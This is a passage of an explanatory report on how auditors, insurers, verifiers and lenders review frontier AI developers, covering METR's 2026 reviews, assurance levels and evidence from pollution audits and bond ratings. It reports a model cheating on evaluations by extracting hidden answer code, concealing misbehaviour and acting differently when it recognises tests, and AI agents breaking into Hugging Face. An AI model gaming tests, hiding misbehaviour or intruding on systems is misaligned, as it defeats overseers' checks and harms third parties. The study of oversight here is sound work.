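# Incentives of auditors, insurers and lenders who review frontier AI systems

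## Who checks frontier AI systems, and what does each checker stand to lose?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. It counts a company as a developer if the company trains such a system itself or significantly extends one.

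Frontier AI companies test their own models before release and publish some of the results. Outsiders increasingly examine them too. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, desks and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Government institutes also run tests. Insurers examine AI companies before selling them cover, and investors do so before funding them.

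### Why a developer's own tests may not be enough

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why outsiders can help check a model, even though the company that trained it knows it best. First, developers cannot foresee every way others will use or abuse a system, and a close-knit team may talk itself out of its doubts. Second, developers compete on speed and market share, which pressures safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early.

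In its filing to go public, Anthropic says that it must itself decide when a model has been tested enough to release, and it does not guarantee that its safeguards are adequate, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

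Business customers can demand better evidence or buy elsewhere, but people who never bought the product can't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Whether OpenAI's customers were happy with the product made no difference to Hugging Face. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, contrasts frontier AI with electrical goods, where the buyer is usually the person who gets the shock, so buyers push manufacturers towards serious safety testing. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on third parties, and customer demand is a weak substitute for their consent.

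Full publication would not solve the problem either, because some details would help attackers or competitors and many need an expert to interpret them. A reviewer is meant to address this by examining confidential material and reporting conclusions that others can rely on.

### Tests, audits, certificates and policies

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. An audit is an outside check of a company's safety or security claims against a standard. The auditor may use evaluations as evidence, but may also read internal records and interview staff. A developer could fail an audit even if its model did well on every evaluation, for example because too many employees could copy the model onto a memory stick.

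Many existing exercises called audits fall short of what the term implies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard or certification, and an assessment of the whole system. Most of the audits it examined lacked an external, independent auditor. But more than 66% of them were concepts or proposals, so the finding is better evidence of how researchers write about audits than of how firms conduct them.

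A certificate is a statement that a product or organisation has met a standard. Its reader sees the verdict but usually little of the evidence. Some governments now license or designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to issue such verdicts on AI developers. "Assurance" means all work that gives other people grounded confidence in a claim, including evaluations, audits and certificates. Usage is not settled, and Kim and Lai (2026) distinguish assurance from auditing in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*.

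A liability insurer pays for harm that the policyholder is legally required to compensate. It can cover a system it considers dangerous if the price is high enough. But to decide whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions (insurers call this underwriting), it has to examine the system in some way. Insurers often base policies for AI risks on simulated tests of how likely errors are, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes as a "de facto audit".

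### Who pays for a $5 billion accident?

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from an invented example. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident. The accident would do $5 billion of harm to outsiders, and the courts would hold the company liable for all of it.

If a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in harm, the expected harm is $50 million a year. But if the company has only $1 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $10 million a year. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages it may owe, so the threat of those damages does not fully deter it. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 million a year would be a bargain for everyone else, but the company has no financial reason to buy it.

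Now suppose the company buys liability insurance, for which it pays a premium. The company pays the first $100 million of any loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays at most $2 billion, called the policy limit. After the accident, the victims collect $100 million under the deductible, $2 billion from the insurer, and the company's remaining $900 million. That totals $3 billion and leaves $2 billion of harm uncompensated.

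The insurer's claims average $20 million a year, so it will want a premium somewhat above that. It may also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If reinsurers take $1.5 billion of the $2 billion risk, the first insurer keeps $500 million. What the insurer owes also depends on exclusions, the clauses that remove named kinds of loss from a policy. With an exclusion for generative AI, the insurer in this example might owe nothing. Such clauses are common. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026.

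The policy improves the company's behaviour only if the insurer checks whether the safeguard is there and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer takes $20 million off the premium for a company that installs the safeguard, the company saves that sum plus its own average loss of $10 million. It buys the safeguard because it gains $30 million by spending $20 million. If the insurer charges the same premium regardless, the company saves only $10 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

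For smaller accidents, insurance can make companies less careful. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an $800 million accident. Without insurance, it bears the whole loss, an average of $8 million a year, and would spend $5 million to prevent it. With insurance, it bears only the deductible, an average of $1 million a year, so it has little financial reason to spend the $5 million unless the insurer rewards or requires the precaution. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that moral hazard grows with the policy limit, and that insurers try to limit it with deductibles, monitoring, conditions on cover and premiums based on each client's risk.

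If the company in the example worries only about the $5 billion accident, the policy is worth nothing to it, because it would lose everything with or without insurance. Weil makes this point about real developers and concludes that the law should require them to buy insurance.

Real developers are much richer than the company in the example. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, so a $5 billion judgment would hurt the company without ruining it. But the conceivable harms are larger too. For comparison, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. Insurance limits are much lower. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50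 million, which is 1% of the cost of the invented accident.

### Four checkers compared

The table sets out the usual arrangement for four kinds of checker. Particular contracts and laws depart from it.

| | Paid auditor | Government-licensed verifier | Liability insurer | Lender or investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires it? | The developer | The developer, choosing among licensed bodies | The developer, when it buys a policy | Nobody: it checks before committing its own money |
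| Who pays it? | The developer, sometimes with philanthropic support | The developer | The developer, through premiums | It bears the cost and hopes to recover it from interest or profits |
| What does it lose if it clears an unsafe system? | Reputation, future clients, possibly a lawsuit | The same, and possibly its licence | The claims it must pay | Repayment of the loan, or the value of its shares |
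| How soon? | After harm occurs and someone traces it to a poor audit, if anyone does | When the licensing authority acts | When claimants settle or win in court, which can take years | For shares, as soon as the market reacts; for loans, when the borrower stops paying |
| Up to what amount? | Its future fees, plus its own assets if a court finds it liable | The value of its licensed business, plus the same liability | The policy limit, less any reinsurance, and never more than its capital | The amount it lent or invested |

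The developer pays three of the four checkers, so the source of the money cannot by itself distinguish a good checker from a bad one. The difference is in which events cost them money, and an insurer's incentives are the opposite of those of an auditor who lives on fees. The insurer loses money when harm occurs and a valid claim follows. The auditor may lose money when it reports a fault, because the developer can give next year's contract to a more lenient auditor.

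As a rough illustration, suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from the company in the example and is sure it will lose the contract if it reports the 1% risk. If it cared only about money, it would report the risk only if an accident would cost it more than $200 million, since 1% of $200 million is $2 million. Independent evaluators of frontier AI are small organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. An organisation of that size probably couldn't pay $200 million, so auditors can be judgment-proof too.

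The calculation leaves out professional pride and the other clients who might value a reviewer's reputation for strictness. We need evidence from other industries to judge how lenient paid reviewers actually are with their clients.

By contrast, an insurer that mistakes the 1% risk for a 0.1% risk and charges a premium of $3 million still faces claims averaging $20 million a year, so it loses an average of $17 million a year before any reinsurance. That gives it a good reason to examine the risk closely. But it also has a client to keep, and Trout records the complaint that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win market share. Its losses also stop at the policy limit, so a $5 billion accident and a $50 billion accident cost it the same if both exceed that limit. Weil, who would like insurers to take over the verifier's job, accepts that for the most extreme catastrophes an insurer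 has no more at stake than a paid auditor. An insurer also loses nothing from harm for which no court will hold the developer responsible. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* makes the related point that insurance will mainly address legal liability and does not suit every category of AI risk.

Lenders and investors lose money when harm damages the developer. In the example, they can lose at most $1 billion between them, because that is all the company is worth, and they do not bear the other $4 billion of harm. An investor also gains if an early release succeeds, so may be less willing to support a delay than a lender, who earns the same interest either way.

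Infobae reports that Anthropic lists economic and operational independence from the developer among its conditions for outside evaluators. Removing the developer's fee takes away one reason to be lenient, but an unpaid evaluator still needs access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues think this alone may create pressure to avoid findings that would upset the developer. Working unpaid also doesn't give the evaluator a financial reason to be thorough, since it loses little except its reputation when it misses something.

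The checkers also differ in power. An insurer can refuse cover, a lender can refuse money, and a verifier can refuse a certificate, but an auditor may have only its report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do without support from other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The law so far provides only some of that support. California's new rules for AI auditors, for instance, do not require any developer to get an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

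Whether any of these arrangements protects the public also depends on what a review covers, how thorough the reviewer is, and how long the result holds. Critics of OpenAI's new programme complain that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The same developer may be paying the auditor, the verifier and the insurer, which may give them less reason to be thorough. A result may not hold for long if, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

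## What happens in an independent review before release?

An independent review of an AI model should follow roughly the same steps as an audit in any other industry. The reviewer and the developer agree on what to examine and by what standard. The reviewer gets access, tests the model and its safeguards, and examines how the company makes decisions and protects its secrets. The reviewer then reports any faults, checks the fixes and publishes a conclusion. As of December 2025, no review had done all this thoroughly enough for Brundage and colleagues to call it a frontier AI audit.

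Two METR reviews from 2026 show what happens in practice. One examined GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and its findings were published in June (METR, 2026). The other, in the spring, examined Anthropic's written case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). This second review took place after Opus 4.6 was released, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives a dated account of the steps, which is rare.

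### Agreeing on scope and standard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how its members use outside assessors. A developer's own staff first test whether a model crosses a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can join at either stage. They may confirm the company's work by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the company lacks.

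These jobs protect the public to very different degrees. A reviewer who only re-runs the company's tests can catch a mistake in them but will probably miss a danger the company never thought to test for. A biologist who helps the company write its tests isn't checking the company.

A reviewer also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. According to Brundage and colleagues, there are no agreed criteria yet for frontier AI that are detailed enough, so a reviewer may have to use the developer's. METR, for example, judged GPT-5.6 Sol against the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. If a company sets its threshold too high, a model can pass an honest review and still be dangerous.

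A review's scope can also be too narrow for some readers. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in self-improvement. METR tested the model on software tasks, so METR's conclusion is of little use to someone worried about biological weapons.

### Getting access and enough time

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A reviewer who tests an early checkpoint may miss a danger that appears only in the released version. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send prompts and read answers without seeing how the model computes them. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also gave METR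 updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR does not say how long it had for this work. Other reviewers have had very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the access times that developers and evaluators have made public. These may not be representative, and some details may be wrong because an AI model compiled the list and miclchen only spot-checked it.

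According to the list, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, and its American counterpart, CAISI, had one week. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the right experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, has a similar figure for substantially new systems. The British institute had 15% of the 20 business days. The longest recent window on miclchen's list is for GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before its August 2025 release and evaluated for three weeks.

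The length of a test matters because a tester may have to try many prompts, or give the model better tools, before the model shows a dangerous ability. If a three-day test finds nothing, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test was too short to bring it out.

### Testing what the model can do

Reviewers need tests that resemble the real danger and records of how the model got its results. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test about pathogens, which might measure general knowledge of microbiology but provide little evidence of whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

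METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the records matter. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

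The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating. If it counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. If it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. A hurried reviewer who looked only at the scores would have reported more than 270 hours without noticing the cheating.

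METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, which may well be right. It based that conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company under review.

Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. METR (2026) raised this problem in a separate review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's tests of its behaviour, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

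### Testing the safeguards

A reviewer testing safeguards needs the model as the public will use it, a version without the safeguards for comparison, and permission to attack the model. The reviewer tries to get forbidden help, for instance by rewording a request or spreading it over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that training a model to refuse often changes it only superficially and leaves the harmful abilities accessible. It also accepts that results depend heavily on the tester's skill, and that outsiders may find the most dangerous attacks only after release.

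Reviewers find more when they have more time. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A three-day review would probably have missed some of them.

A reviewer can also test the right model in a different setup from the one that is released. Developers put filters around a model, connect it to tools and route some requests to other models, and they can change any of this without retraining. If a developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the review, the reviewer's finding may no longer apply to the product.

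### Examining security and governance

A reviewer who stops at the model can be right about it and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this can happen:

- The company may have a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research version with fewer restrictions than the public product.
- It may change the settings of the system after the test.
- It may combine parts that are safe separately into something unsafe, for example by letting a model that behaves well in conversation run a long chain of tools by itself.
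- It may protect its public product well and the model's weights badly. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it without any of the company's safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and its uses, its security, and how staff decide to release a model. The evidence would include incident reports, records of past decisions and interviews. A rushed reviewer may read the company's release policy without finding out whether anyone follows it. The Frontier Model Forum's account is narrower: it concentrates on tests of models and safeguards, and expressly leaves out broader auditing.

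Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.6 illustrates the case for examining the company. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to argue that the model could not automate AI research. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

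METR learned from Anthropic's correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also pointed out that a chance below 50% could be 1% or 49%, and that the survey's title and introduction showed that Anthropic wanted to know whether it could rule out the danger. No test of the model would have uncovered these faults. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check for itself whether Anthropic had pressed staff to change their answers, though it had no particular reason to suspect this.

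METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating dangerous science. Public use also made METR more confident in its sabotage review. A reviewer working before release has no such record of public use. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have called some of the faults critical.

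### Reporting faults and checking fixes

METR received Anthropic's non-public material on 6 March. It sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April. Seeing the reviewer's views before the review is final lets the company correct factual errors, but it also lets the company try to persuade the reviewer to drop an unwelcome finding. Outsiders can judge which happened only if the reviewer publishes what changed.

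METR wrote one review of Anthropic's report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The second review dropped two criticisms, including an objection to the claim that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) released both versions on 8 May and promised another if Anthropic's revised report differed in important ways from what METR had assumed.

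So METR gave credit for a fix it had not yet seen. This matters little when the fix is a reworded sentence. But to check a repaired safeguard, a reviewer would need access to the new system and time to attack it again, because a developer can block only the prompt in the reviewer's report and leave the underlying weakness in place.

The process took about seven weeks, and METR published three months after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic would have had to start much earlier, or delay the release, for this review to affect the decision.

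### Publishing a conclusion

METR took no money for either review. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

Both companies could still have stopped METR from publishing. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

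Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of its report, but it removed nothing. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not veto a whole review.

Some evidence suggests that the companies have used these powers sparingly. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of these omissions affected the conclusions or the tone. But the published reviews are only those that no company blocked, so they don't show how often companies block reviews.

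The public gets less detail about other reviews. In announcing GPT-5.6, OpenAI credits "expert organizations" and "trusted partners" with helping to test its defences. Readers can't tell from these phrases who tested what, or for how long.

### Four levels of assurance

Because reviews differ, saying only that someone reviewed a model means little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to rely on a review. The level describes the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, whether or not it is favorable, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

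| Level | Time | Access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, and some internal documents about it | "We found no sign of this danger in the time we had" | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
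| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of incidents and decisions, staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules" | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model, any relevant record or employee, continuous monitoring | "The company has carried out no large training run without our knowledge" | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
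| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All this plus checks on hardware, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | "The company is complying, even if we assume it is trying to cheat" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In practice, the levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, and checks that the model it tested is the one the company has released. This can reveal carelessness, but the auditor still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to detect deception. AAL-4 is for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

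Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the frontier. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027.

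They count an earlier METR review, of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR (2025) saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of that report. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly equivalent in level, since METR had several kinds of API access and limited internal information. Three working days with a model is not enough to meet even AAL-1.

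At the end of 2025, most evaluators had less access than METR. Brundage and colleagues found that most had only an ordinary customer's access, under confidential contracts that differed from one job to the next. Few assessed safeguards or a company's safety culture, and almost all assessed the system at a single point in time, with no arrangement to reassess it when the developer changed it. METR's 2026 reviews went further into internal documents but still lacked much that AAL-2 requires. For example, METR did not reproduce the survey of Anthropic's staff, and neither of its accounts indicates that it confirmed which version of the model customers were using.

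### Deep access and the protection of secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. At least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues, and each additional person who can reach a model's weights gives thieves someone else to bribe or hack. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after proving that they can protect it.

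Somebody has to decide what information the review needs. A developer making that decision can withhold a document in good faith because it has not realised that the document matters, while a reviewer may need to see a lot of irrelevant material to find what is relevant.

Reviewers cannot answer some questions from outside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks a reviewer needs deep access to the company's internal systems to tell an honest model from one that lies well, and the usual evaluation before release does not provide that access.

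A developer can give reviewers deep access without handing over its secrets. Reviewers can work at the developer's offices, or on secured laptops that the developer issues and monitors. Companies negotiating a merger already let a separate team read confidential files in a closed environment. The developer can also divide the work so no single reviewer sees everything.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where a reviewer can run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. This prevents the developer from learning the test questions and training the model to pass. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but as of January 2026 only on small models that were not in commercial use.

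None of this helps if the company refuses to show the auditor something. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow the practice of financial auditing and count an unjustified refusal against the company. To do that, an auditor must be free to tell the public about the refusal, but a company that can veto what the auditor publishes may block this.

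## Do reviewers go easy on the companies that choose and pay them?

METR reviews models without charging, but an auditor that depends on fees has to consider whether the client will hire it again. If an auditor that cared only about money found that a model was unsafe, it would compare the expected cost of reporting this with the expected cost of keeping quiet.

### When leniency pays

In an invented example, an auditor expects to earn $10 million in future fees from a developer whose model is unsafe. If the auditor fails the model, the chance of losing the client rises by 40 percentage points, which costs it $4 million on average. If it passes the model, there is a 1% chance of serious harm. If harm occurs, there is a 50% chance that investigators trace it to the auditor's mistake, and the auditor then faces a $100 million penalty. The average cost of passing the model is therefore 1% of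 50% of $100 million, or $0.5 million. Passing the model instead of failing it saves the auditor $3.5 million on average.

More generally, honesty is the cheaper choice only when

chance of harm × chance of tracing it × penalty > added chance of losing the client × future fees.

The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of failing the model | Expected cost of passing it | Cheaper verdict |
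|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $0.5 million | Pass |
| Investigators trace every accident | $4 million | $1 million | Pass |
| The chance of harm is 10% | $4 million | $5 million | Fail |
| The penalty is $1 billion, and the auditor can pay it | $4 million | $5 million | Fail |
| The developer cannot drop the auditor | Nothing | $0.5 million | Fail |
| A second reviewer repeats one review in five, and a wrong pass costs the auditor $20 million in lost business | $4 million | $4.5 million | Fail |

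Better investigations after an accident do little here. A larger penalty works only if it exceeds $800 million, which is more than a small auditor could pay. Rarer disasters require even larger penalties. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, the penalty has to exceed $80 billion.

The last two changes in the table work because they don't depend on an accident. An auditor whom the developer can't drop has no fees to protect. If a second reviewer repeats a fifth of all reviews and always catches a wrong pass, the auditor's chance of exposure is at least 20%, up from 0.5% in the original example. A penalty of about $17.5 million is then enough to deter a wrong pass.

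The example assumes that the auditor already knows the model is unsafe, but finding out costs money, and an auditor who expects bad news can save that money by not looking. The example also allows only two verdicts, while a real auditor can narrow a test or soften the wording of a report, which pleases the client at much less risk than a false pass.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested remedies of this kind on auditors who measure factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

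Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

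But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 ($480) on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

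- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

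Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59% over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

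The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the smoke readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This means reports became more truthful because firms had better reasons to tell the truth, not just because the new rules attracted more honest firms.

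About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of this difference came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

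The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit.

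We cannot tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, since the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else might have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some checks. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

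The researchers estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the staff who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat has since adopted part of the package. Its revised guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong.

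### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Critics of paid verifiers for AI more often cite credit rating agencies. Weil argues that a developer shopping among licensed verifiers will find the most lenient one, as securities issuers did with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors want the grade to be accurate. The issuer, the company or other body that borrows by selling bonds, wants it to be high because a higher grade lowers the interest it pays.

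Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between the two switches to study the effect of the change. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain why the gap closed, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

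The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a category. It saved the issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as we'd expect if S&P was trying to please its new customers.

However, higher ratings could also be more accurate. An issuer who pays may give the agency private information that shows its bonds are safer than they look. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began to charge issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies that investors paid. It therefore interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that ratings became more informative.

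Payment may have given the agency both better information and a reason to rate bonds too generously. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence of leniency because the researchers could check the auditors' reports against someone else's measurements of the same chimneys, taken within days, while nobody could check a bond rating that way in 1974.

Some more recent evidence points towards leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

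Making investors pay for ratings again would create a different conflict, because investors also prefer certain ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that the positions of investor clients bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that ending issuer pay would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

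### Does a good name keep reviewers honest?

The standard defence of paid reviewers is that their reputation is worth more to them than any client. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument for rating agencies, which is that investors buy based on a rating only while they trust the agency, so no single fee justifies risking that trust.

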